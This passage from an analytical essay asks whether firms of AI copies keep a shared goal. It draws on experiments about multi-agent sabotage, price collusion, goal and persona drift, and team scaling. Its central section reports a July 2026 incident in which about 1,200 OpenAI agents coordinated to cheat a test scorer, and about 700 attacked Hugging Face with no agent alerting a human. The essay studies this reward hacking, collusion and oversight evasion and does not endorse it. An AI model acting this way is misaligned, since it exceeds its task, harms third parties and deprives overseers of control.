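The instances in this experiment never shared a goal, so it tests conflicting instructions rather than the failure of a shared goal. No outcome could satisfy all three users' requests. The conflict has the same structure as the negotiation over the lorry, but with sabotage. The experiment would apply to Dai's firm if the owner, or two of her managers, gave contradictory orders by mistake. Copies that treated their orders as evidence of what the owner wants would stop and ask her which language she prefers. The Mythos 5 instances usually reached a truce,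 but only after some sabotage, and somebody still had to choose the language.

Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to the goal "my task succeeds". Several instances had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all sent requests repeatedly, up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the instances could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. They defected even though their choices matched, which some decision theorists expect to make copies cooperate.

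Copies with competing instructions can still cooperate. Anthropic had between three and eight instances sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny. The instances competed for each sale, but they all gained from charging customers more.

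### Drift in long contexts

Copies that start with one goal may also lose it as they work. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this by having a model manage a simulated share portfolio. Its instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, and it then received news stories and emails from investors that favoured another, such as cutting carbon emissions. None of these messages ordered it to change goals. The drift score is the fall in the share of money invested in line with the original goal, so an instance that goes from 80% without this pressure to 60% under it scores 0.2.

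When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, four models released in 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More emphatic instructions greatly reduced the drift. In a harder version, the model had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then bought the right shares in all 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

The transcript's length alone doesn't seem to cause the drift. Most models drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier part of the transcript with a single repeated token, but drift increased when they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random text. The models seemed to continue whatever pattern their past replies had set, though Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

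In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more explicit instructions. Over 30 steps of pressure, drift stayed at zero in all the newer models, apart from small fluctuations. But when these models took over from an instance of GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, several kept moving away from the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it within ten steps.

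Such handovers would be common in a firm of copies. If the copies rarely drifted on their own, handovers would be safer than in this test because there would be few bad transcripts to inherit. But if the firm started 50 instances from one bad transcript, all 50 could drift. The danger also depends on the task. In a simulated hospital queue, most models recovered even after taking over from an instance that had drifted.

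Menon and colleagues also changed the goal after 15 steps by editing the instructions at the start of a model's own transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, unless it ran in the mode where it reasons at length before acting. An owner who changes the goal could therefore find that long-running instances still follow her old instructions while new instances follow the latest ones.

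A model can also drift from the character its developer gave it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in three models with public weights. They recorded the models' internal activations while the models answered as usual and while they played 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost. The difference gave a scale for how close any reply is to the model's usual character. Other AI systems then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects.

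The models stayed close to their usual character while they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues found that models whose first reply was further from the usual character were more likely to give a harmful answer to the next question.

### Do copies drift apart or together?

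An average drift score can't show whether copies keep to a common goal. A score of 0.2 could mean that every copy puts 20% of its money into the wrong shares, or that one copy in five puts all of its money there. The owner loses in both cases, but the copies still agree with each other in the first, while some work against the rest in the second.

Copies that read different things seem to diverge. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close a reply was to the model's usual character, but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply. The latest message therefore matters more than how close the model was before. An instance that comforts an upset customer in the morning may be back to normal when it checks invoices in the afternoon. On this evidence, copies with different customers would differ at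 any moment but wouldn't necessarily grow further apart every week. However, the study's 15-turn conversations were short compared with a month of work.

In the handover test, too, Menon and colleagues found that runs of the same model, each with different shares and messages, often ended with very different drift scores. Copies that inherit the same bad transcript may therefore diverge, with some returning to the goal and others not.

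When copies of a model have similar conversations, their replies tend to move in the same direction. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two instances of one model debate a controversial topic for 20 turns, and did this for 20 topics and several models. The models' replies started out similar and then moved towards a region typical of each model. When they repeated some of the debates, the replies ended up in similar regions.

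One of Ko and Geiping's measures is weak evidence of separation between models. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. They take any value above 1 as a sign of separation, but the value is always above 1 because the distance already includes that spread. Two models with identical replies would score about 2, and four of the eight models scored lower. The repeated debates are better evidence, as is an earlier Anthropic finding that Ko and Geiping cite. When two instances of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, over 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols.

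Copies given different roles may become more alike as those roles fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gradually lost a strongly marked character within one conversation but hardly moved from their default one. If a firm told one copy to be a reckless inventor and another to be a strict inspector, both might drift back towards the same helpful assistant, which would keep them in harmony but make the inspection less strict.

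These studies of conversation measure style and opinion, not goals, so they are only indirect evidence about a firm. Together with the trading tests, they suggest that copies converge when their situations are similar and diverge when their situations differ. Dai's firm would have both problems, because its copies share a training history but do different jobs.

### Can training remove these failures?

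A defender of Dai's argument could reply that all of this comes from imperfect training and that better training will remove it. Being copied doesn't force a model to bargain over information it would lose nothing by sharing. o3 did this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't. Newer models resisted pressure that had swayed older ones, though they also had clearer instructions. Mythos 5 made peace far more often than Opus 4.6. Developers can also intervene without retraining. Lu and colleagues kept a model's activations within the range of its usual character, which cut harmful replies to prompts assigning it a dangerous role by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

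Retraining one model corrects every copy, so the cost of retraining per worker would fall as the firm grew. Jensen and Meckling would still count that cost as part of agency cost.

The evidence for this reply is indirect, however, because none of these experiments trained a model to work with its copies. They compared different models, which vary in many other ways. Anthropic writes that nothing suggests the failures are permanent, but also that "nothing suggests they will fix themselves". Rare failures also add up. If a firm's copies had 10,000 conflicts a day and reached a truce in 98% of them, 200 a day would remain unresolved.

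Training seems most likely to fix the unwillingness to share, since some models already share freely and simple instructions helped others. Drift will be harder to remove because it comes from the context, and a firm needs its copies to learn from what they read without their goals changing. The developer also has to check whether training has fixed a problem or the models only behave well when observed. Menon and colleagues found that some models wrote in their transcripts that they might be in a test.

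### An experiment that would settle it

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 involved far more agents than any of these tests, but it had no control group. A better test would have 100 instances of one current model run a simulated repair firm for a month. Each would manage its own branch and customers, with the same instruction to maximise the whole firm's profit. The researchers would know every fact in the simulation, so they could estimate how much a perfectly loyal team could earn, given what each instance knows and the cost of sending messages. If the firm earned less than that, the instances would be either making mistakes or pursuing another goal.

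To find out which, the researchers would regularly duplicate each instance together with its context. They would offer one duplicate a deal, disguised as ordinary business, that costs its own branch £1,000 and earns another branch £3,000. They would ask another duplicate which choice earns the firm more. If an instance's duplicates know that accepting the deal earns the firm more but still turn it down, the instance is putting its branch ahead of the firm.

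The experiment would need two comparison firms. One would instruct each instance to maximise its own branch's profit, to show how openly self-interested copies respond to the same deals. The other would give the shared instruction to a mixture of models, to show how much common weights contribute to agreement.

If nearly all the duplicates accept the deal on the last day as well as the first, Dai is right that copies of this model keep a shared goal, and most of the firm's remaining losses come from information costs and mistakes. If acceptance falls in some branches and not others, the copies' goals have diverged. If it falls by about the same amount everywhere, their goals have all changed in the same way, and an auditor who only compared the copies with each other would miss the change. The researchers could then train the model for teamwork and repeat the experiment with a different kind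 of business, to see whether the training also helps with work the model hasn't practised.

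## How about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves in July 2026

Nobody has run that experiment, but in July 2026 a much larger group of near-copies formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI was giving its agents a cybersecurity test when about 1,200 of them began writing to each other, mostly about ways to cheat the test's automated scorer. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents started with no manager and no rules for working together, but within days they had coordinators and rules about which agents could stop others.

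The most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which draws on the agents' messages and on about 1,300 transcripts that include their reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own context, its own task and a budget that limited how long it could run.

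### From a request for help to a hierarchy

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a place where other agents could read its messages, and asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

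About ten hours after the first message, a new agent joined the message board with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, which showed the newcomer that it could skip a check someone had already made. The copy still needed this file to take over, but reading it took the place of the training in Brooks's example, where an experienced programmer spends a month teaching two new people.

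The newcomer became the group's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. During its active periods it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as "a sprawling hierarchy". If so, the hierarchy had several leaders. The coordinator sent nearly 20% of assignments on 9 July but only about 5% two days later, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face.

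Because of the board, the agents also did not have to communicate in pairs. By Brooks's formula, 1,200 workers form 719,400 pairs. Even if each of the 70,000 messages and files had gone to a different pair, nine in ten pairs would have exchanged nothing.

### How far the agents acted as one

On 11 July an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and others confirmed that it worked. Among the 533 agents that had by then been on the board for at least four hours, the share taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents joined in all. Nobody had negotiated terms with them or had the power to pay or dismiss them.

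Agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. They could easily have worked only on those tasks while others looked for a general way past the scorer. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding of this kind, although a small fraction of agents did stay with their own tasks, and the others preferred joint work that might help them too. The o3 instances that Yadav and colleagues tested also lost nothing by sharing, but they often withheld information.

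Agents could answer some questions about the scorer only by risking their own tasks. The main coordinator appointed long-running agents to recruit volunteers from among agents with little budget left. In one early case, an agent agreed to try something that might end its run and promised to report the result. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents concluded that it would not return and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

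This resembles the self-sacrifice that Shulman expected of emulations, but many of the volunteers had little to lose. Some had almost used up their budgets. Others had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have, and believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One agent still had a very large budget but reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". An agent in that position also gains nothing by volunteering, so its decision is still some evidence that it gave weight to the others' results.

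Mother Jones reports that Andrew Hall, who studies the political economy of superintelligence at Anthropic, was struck by how far the agents put collective efforts above individual goals. The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack were more mixed. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model list the reasons 100 agents gave for joining in the busiest hour, allowing several per agent. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted a solution or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, but the gap between 97 and 21 is large.

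The agents also had unusually little to disagree about. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by getting round the scorer, and a general way of doing that would have worked for every agent. Copies could therefore have cooperated on most of these projects even if each had only the indexical goal "my task passes".

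### What coordination cost them

Agents duplicated each other's work from the start. The founder of the main message board didn't know that another board had opened about five hours earlier. The coordinator wrote in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts", and in some assignments it told agents which parts of a job to leave to others.

In less than a day, the board became so full that a listing of its top level came to 14 megabytes, as much text as about twenty novels. One agent created a mailbox, a separate folder for messages to itself, and announced it to the others, but no agent ever used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same problem and invented the mailbox again, apparently without knowing of the first. This time the idea caught on, but the earliest clear case of an agent copying it came about eight hours later. Although the agents shared the same weights and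 could all have understood the idea at once, about thirteen hours passed between the first mailbox and the first known copy.

The agents also needed rules for the things they shared. An agent could claim ownership of a piece of work, tell the others to hold off, or veto a plan. This worked well in one case, when a file that a joint project needed had disappeared and its owner didn't respond. An agent with a spare copy looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

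Other cases went worse. One agent proposed a riskier step, gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Another ordered a hold, then found that someone had overwritten shared work anyway, and couldn't tell whether this was careless or hostile. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored requests to pause, although on another occasion the agents waited for a coordinator's permission.

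On 13 July an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. Anyone could post under any name, and at least one agent worried that others might do so on purpose. The agents therefore began to use digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. Signatures only prevent impersonation if agents check them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without doing so.

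Dai expects copies to trust what they tell each other because they share values. These agents first had to establish who a message came from. Even a perfectly loyal team would need to do this, since members who receive an order to hold need to know whether it came from the owner of the work.

Wijk and colleagues sorted about 70,000 messages by format. They classed about 27% as questions or requests, and about 5% as assignments, holds, vetoes and similar attempts to organise the work. Most of the others passed on answers, ideas and results. These shares leave out the time agents spent reading, which may have exceeded the time they spent writing.

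Fast communication also spread mistakes. The agents' computing environments restarted occasionally, and one agent, which thought it had found a pattern, warned others that a new wave of restarts was coming. They sped up their plans to finish before it, but no wave came at the predicted time.

A mistake about the scorer wasted far more effort. Within hours the group had answers that would have passed, but agents had concluded from a published description of the test that the scorer would reject any answer they had obtained improperly. The attack on Hugging Face and most of the group's other large projects were attempts to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

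### When an agent's own task came first

Agent 49903 proposed one of the risky kinds of experiment, and several other agents tried it. Agent 49903 then prepared a more ambitious version for the end of its own run. Minutes before submitting its answer, it estimated that this version might have more than a 20% chance of ruining its task, and removed it.

Suppose such an experiment has one chance in a hundred of helping 300 other agents pass. An agent that counted every task equally would expect to gain three passes and lose a fifth of one, so it would go ahead. An agent that cared mainly about its own task would stop, as 49903 did. But 49903 also thought the existing evidence was strong, so it may not have expected the experiment to help anyone much.

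Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to put it off for two hours. A colleague urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A weighed fairness against the budget it would waste and appears to have given in, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

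In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the effort of holding KAM1196A to its promise is monitoring, which makes it an agency cost between copies. If KAM1196A had cared as much about the other tasks as about its own, its colleague would only have had to tell it the facts. Part of the message only gave facts, so the agency cost here may have been small.

A few agents traded, though explicit trades made up a very small part of the traffic. One agent offered to run a background program for another if the other would do the same, and OpenAI describes agents offering their expertise in exchange for help. Members of a team with one payoff don't need such deals, because each would help whenever doing so left the team better off.

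The agents also disagreed about what was acceptable, even though they had identical weights. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, but nearly all of them carried on. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it should email a real researcher to request access to data. An agent that had made two of the discoveries behind the attack vetoed the email as going too far, and the first agent dropped the idea.

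### Why they cooperated

OpenAI trains some of its agents to work in teams, and it believes this training carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. *Liquid Intelligence*, an essay about the incident, calls the agents' willingness to serve a collective the most surprising part of the incident, because they apparently had no training to do so. If OpenAI is right, their cooperation is less surprising, and it may be better evidence about one company's training than about copying. Outsiders can't yet check this, because OpenAI's agreement with the METR and Redwood investigators excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

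*The Hugging Face Cascade* compares the rush to join the attack to the economist Timur Kuran's account of revolutions. Each agent joins once the number of participants reaches its threshold. If one agent acts unprompted, a second needs to see one participant, a third needs to see two, and so on, then all 533 end up taking part. If the second agent instead needs to see two participants, and no other agent needs fewer, the first acts alone. A small difference in thresholds can therefore determine whether nearly all the agents take part or almost none do, and near-unanimity doesn't necessarily mean that they share a goal.

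At least one agent's reasoning fits this account: it recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, partly because its peers were doing it. However, participation also rose sharply just after agents had shown that the attack worked, and that news would have made joining attractive to each agent regardless of how many others had joined. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing agents that saw the news when few had joined with agents that saw it when many had.

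AI Village, a project where agents built on different companies' models work alongside each other, provides a rough comparison. Coordination there is also messy, and agents often drift from their stated goals. But according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, the project's observers had not seen agents leave their goals to build up resources for the group. Copying might explain the difference, but OpenAI's training or the impossible tasks might explain it just as well.

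Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was less surprised. He points out in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) that collaboration between agents is a trend across the industry.

Observers also disagree about what to call such a group. David Rein, a METR researcher who did not work on the report, called it a "mini-society", according to Mother Jones. Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, suggests that if the whole swarm counts as one computing unit, messages between agents resemble its internal state. The comparison with a society fits the evidence better. One agent could build on another's experiments without repeating them, which supports Rao's comparison, but the agents needed signatures to establish which of them was speaking, and the parts of one mind normally don't.

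Patel describes the incident as the rise and fall of "agent civilizations". Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that Patel makes the agents sound too human, and would prefer the style of an accident report. The same caution applies to the word "sacrifice", although the agents used it themselves, because a volunteer gave up only its chance of passing a test.

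### How reliable the evidence is

About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of copies were on the board, and they were not typical. Most had impossible tasks, and OpenAI says that those using a very large amount of reasoning drove the incident. The figure of over 90% comes from an even narrower group, the agents that had already spent four hours on the board. A copy with a task it could finish might have ignored the board.

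Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the agents' coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction. Some experiments needed one agent to take a risk and another to use the result, so an agent working alone could not have run them. But by 13 July the group had not found a general way past the scorer.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. By early that day, all eleven agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. The agents had been on the board for little more than three days, which is too short to show whether their rules would have stabilised or broken down.

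OpenAI also restricted the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the days around the attack. The investigators had six days on site and could not run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they mark in the text.

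The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found that it often made mistakes and adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. They also ran automated searches for team structures and large joint projects, but had little time to read the results.

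*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a critical post, raises the possibility that the most striking quotations are cherry-picked. The quotations show that some agents reasoned this way, but not how many did. The number of messages is firmer evidence because it comes from a copy of the board. The figure of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

### What each of the three positions can claim

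Those who expect copies to avoid agency costs can point to how quickly the agents cooperated without pay, contracts or anyone in charge. They can also claim some support for Sotala's idea that copies understand each other well. The founder's first request for help was so short that an outsider could hardly have understood it, but agents often understood such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that similar models doing similar tasks may have had enough in common to work out what the messages left unsaid.

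OpenAI had told the agents to solve their tasks in a particular way, and they worked together to avoid doing so. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none did. This cooperation without loyalty to an owner is closer to the firm Patel fears, whose copies agree with each other but not with the shareholders, than to Dai's.

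Those who doubt that identical weights produce identical goals can cite 49903's decision, the pressure on KAM1196A and the few trades. These cases are rare, but the agents had few reasons to come into conflict. If only the first ten agents to beat the scorer could have passed, each would have had a reason to keep its discoveries to itself. The incident gives no direct evidence of what they would have done in that case.

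The evidence best supports the view that a shared goal does not remove information costs. Even agents that were eager to help each other duplicated work, missed announcements and overwrote files, and they had to spend effort on mailboxes, countdowns and signatures. The first of these costs appeared within a day, and all of them within five days, in a group about the size of a medium-sized company. But the costs did not visibly stop the group from growing. Message traffic peaked on 11 July, when hundreds of agents were working on the attack, and fell sharply after many of them stopped running the next morning.

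## Whether adding copies keeps raising output

About 1,200 agents organised themselves in July 2026, but nobody could compare what they achieved with what 600 would have achieved. Dai's argument requires such a comparison. A firm of copies can keep growing if the thousandth copy adds as much output as the tenth, but if output levels off or falls, the firm has a best size even when every copy is loyal.

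### A formula for teams of any size

Computer engineers have long faced the same question, because a machine with twice as many processors is rarely twice as fast. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, describes the shortfall with a formula that has two sources of loss. If one copy produces 1 unit of output, *n* copies produce

*n* / (1 + *s*(*n* − 1) + *k* *n*(*n* − 1)).

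Here *s* is the share of the work that only one copy can do at a time, and *k* is the work needed to keep each pair of copies consistent with each other. The last term grows with the number of pairs, as Brooks's communication channels do, and Gunther compares it to Brooks's rule that adding people to a late project makes it later.

Suppose a program would take one copy 1,000 hours to write. If *s* is 0.05, then 50 of those hours are work that only one copy can do at a time, such as editing a central file, and the copies can divide the other 950. If *k* is 0.0001, each copy also spends a ten-thousandth of the 1,000 hours, or six minutes, coordinating with each of the others. A team of 97 copies then needs 9.8 hours for the divided work, 50 for the work that can't be divided and 9.6 for coordination. It finishes in 69.4 hours, which is 14.4 times as fast as one copy and about as fast as a team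 of any size can be. With 1,000 copies, the divided work takes less than an hour, but each copy spends 100 hours coordinating with the others and the job takes 151.

Output peaks at √((1 − *s*)/*k*) copies. If the communication overhead *k* falls to a hundredth of its value, the peak moves from about 97 copies to about 975. Output at the peak rises by only a third, from 14.4 to about 19.2, because *s* alone caps output at 1/*s*, or 20.

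| Copies | Output if *k* = 0.0001 | Output if *k* = 0.000001 | Output if *k* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 14.4 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 19.2 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 16.6 | 20.0 |

These values of *s* and *k* are illustrations, and real values depend on the work. In Gunther's examples from computing, a parallel search through text has almost no loss of either kind, while updating shared database records has both. Copies that read separate documents would be close to the text search, and copies that edit one plan would be close to the database updates.

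### When the work grows with the firm

A growing firm usually takes on more customers instead of finishing one job faster. If the work that can't be divided is something the firm does once, such as writing the year's plan, new customers don't add to it. Output is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*n*, a rule John Gustafson proposed in 1988. With *s* at 0.05, 1,000 copies produce about 950 times as much as one. Gunther adds that engineers have found it hard to achieve growth this close to linear.

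Output is capped again if every new order adds to a shared queue. Suppose each order takes an hour, including three minutes with a single approver. The approver can handle 20 orders an hour, however many copies are waiting. A firm of copies could copy the approver too, which removes the queue if the approvals are independent. But if all the approvals draw on one budget, each pair of approvers has to check with each other before spending, and this checking replaces the queue.

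A person can also be the bottleneck. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats AI agents as processors and human judgement about anything new as the part of the work that can't be divided among them. More agents therefore don't help with a task that is mostly new, but they let the same person get through more routine work. Patel's firm avoids this limit by giving the judgement to an AI chief executive, but the limit would return if the firm's owners wanted to approve important decisions themselves.

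Dai's loosely managed divisions also look better when the work grows. On the first set of numbers above, one team of 970 copies writing a single program produces less than 7 units, while ten teams of 97, each writing its own program, produce 144 in total. The formula limits how many copies can usefully work on one closely connected job, but one firm can run many separate jobs. As with Dai's divisions, though, common ownership adds nothing if the teams never deal with each other.

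Yadav and colleagues simulated a company in which the amount of work to do grew with the number of instances. Increasing the number from 10 to 20 raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's output by 81% but did not raise DeepSeek-R1's.

### Five copies on one program

When the amount of work is fixed, the gains from adding copies can disappear even in very small teams. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave sets of 20 small programming tasks to teams of one to five copies of the same model and measured how long the teams took. They tested Amdahl's law, which is Gunther's formula without the cost per pair. In their most divisible set, 18 of the 20 tasks were independent, and under the law five copies could work at most 3.6 times as fast as one. In their most sequential set, the limit was 1.2 times.

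When Mieczkowski and colleagues assigned the tasks in advance, the teams roughly followed the law. They gained most on divisible work and almost nothing on sequential work, with a median speed-up of 1.36 overall. When the copies chose their own tasks, the median was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single copy. Copies edited the same file at the same time, replaced another copy's finished work, and started tasks before the ones they depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

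The copies had no rival tasks to protect, so most of this loss probably came from a lack of information. Some of it may be easy to avoid, since the researchers removed much of it just by assigning the work. But they knew which tasks depended on which because they had designed them. A firm with a new project would have to spend time working out those dependencies.

Choosing their own tasks did help the copies in one way. A faster copy could take over a slow one's unfinished work, and the usual wait for the slowest copy fell from 2.6 seconds to 1.4.

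Speed also doesn't account for token use. On sequential work with tasks assigned in advance, the teams on average used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single copy and were 1.13 times as fast. In teams that chose their own tasks, token use rose with the number of copies, but speed didn't.

### One agent or several on the same budget

Adding a copy usually adds computing too, so a team may do better simply because it has spent more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, removed this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same budget. They tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a set of tasks and one of five ways to organise the work. One was a single agent. The other four were teams whose members

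- worked separately, with their answers simply joined together at the end;
- took assignments from an orchestrator, an instance that divides the task and combines the results;
- debated as equals; or
- had an orchestrator and could also message each other.

A longer account, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the results for each set of tasks. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, so +81% in finance means a rise from 35% to 63%.

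| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average over all tasks and kinds of team was a loss of 0.3%, but this hides differences between tasks. In finance, one agent could look into news and regulation while another read company filings and a third studied operations, and the orchestrator combined the results. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. When a team did it, the orchestrator had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. The recipe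 took only a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent had useful work to do.

Stronger single agents gained less from working in a team. Kim and colleagues found that when a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, a team was more likely to worsen results than improve them. A stronger agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct, but a team still has to use part of the fixed budget for messages. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work.

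This success rate may overstate how well the rule works. Each configuration in those two sets had only 20 problems, so a single agent could score above 45% by luck, and the same luck would make the team look worse by comparison. Office tasks are an exception to the rule, because debating teams did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle.

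The budgets were also very small, averaging about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, so a team of four had about 1,200 per member for both the work and the messages. A single agent took about seven turns per task, compared with 28 for a team with an orchestrator and 44 for a team that combined an orchestrator with direct messages. From figures like these, Kim and colleagues predict that ten agents would take 157 turns. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, members of teams larger than three or four have too little left for reasoning. Their estimate is shaky because it combines teams that differ in organisation as well as size. When they tried teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

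The result applies to a manager who has a fixed amount of computing and must decide whether to divide it. Dai's firm, however, can buy more computing for every copy it adds, and the alternative to one firm of 1,000 copies is ten firms of 100. To test Dai's claim, researchers would have to compare copies working together with the same number working apart.

### More copies with more tokens

A group of agents can do much better than a single agent when it may use more resources. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that an instance of Claude Opus 4 directing several instances of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's own research tasks. One task was to find every board member of the technology companies in the S&P 500. The group succeeded by dividing the companies among its agents, while the single agent searched slowly,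 one company at a time, and failed.

The team and the single agent were not compared on equal computing. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and the single agent used about four times as many as a chat, so the team used nearly four times as many as the single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore have come from using more tokens. But a single agent might not have used the extra tokens as well, because they would all have had to pass through one context. The team also combined two models, so its agents weren't all copies of one model.

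The early versions had coordination problems. The lead agent started 50 subagents for simple questions. When it gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers fixed these problems by telling the lead agent how many subagents each kind of question needed and instructing it to give each one a clear objective and limits. But the lead agent still had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish before it could continue, which is the kind of queue *s* measures.

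A 2026 experiment more closely resembles a firm of copies. Anthropic gave identical instructions to 45 agents built on the same model, asking them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents could coordinate on a forum. Other agents reviewed each finding, and a separate agent decided whether it was real and new. The Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

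That is about ten flaws per million tokens with the forum and three without it. But roughly half of the 266 flaws found with the forum were in parts of the programs where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the core code that both groups searched, Anthropic considers the two methods about equal per token. That comparison may be a little unfair to the forum group, because its 27 million tokens include those it used to search elsewhere. The forum group could both share findings and choose where to look. Testing another 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum would have shown how much sharing helped.

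The forum group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it was not running out of easy ones. But it always had 45 agents, so we can't infer from the steady rate how much another agent would add. The agents also didn't depend on each other's work, so if one missed a flaw, the others could carry on.

Group size mattered more when the agents' work had to fit together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents proposed changes to a common program, and a change counted only when it became part of the main version. Larger groups got a smaller proportion of their changes into the main version, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, most of which were never added. Some of the collisions happened because the agents thought alike. In an early trial, 18 of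 30 agents that started together gave their separate lines of work the same name.

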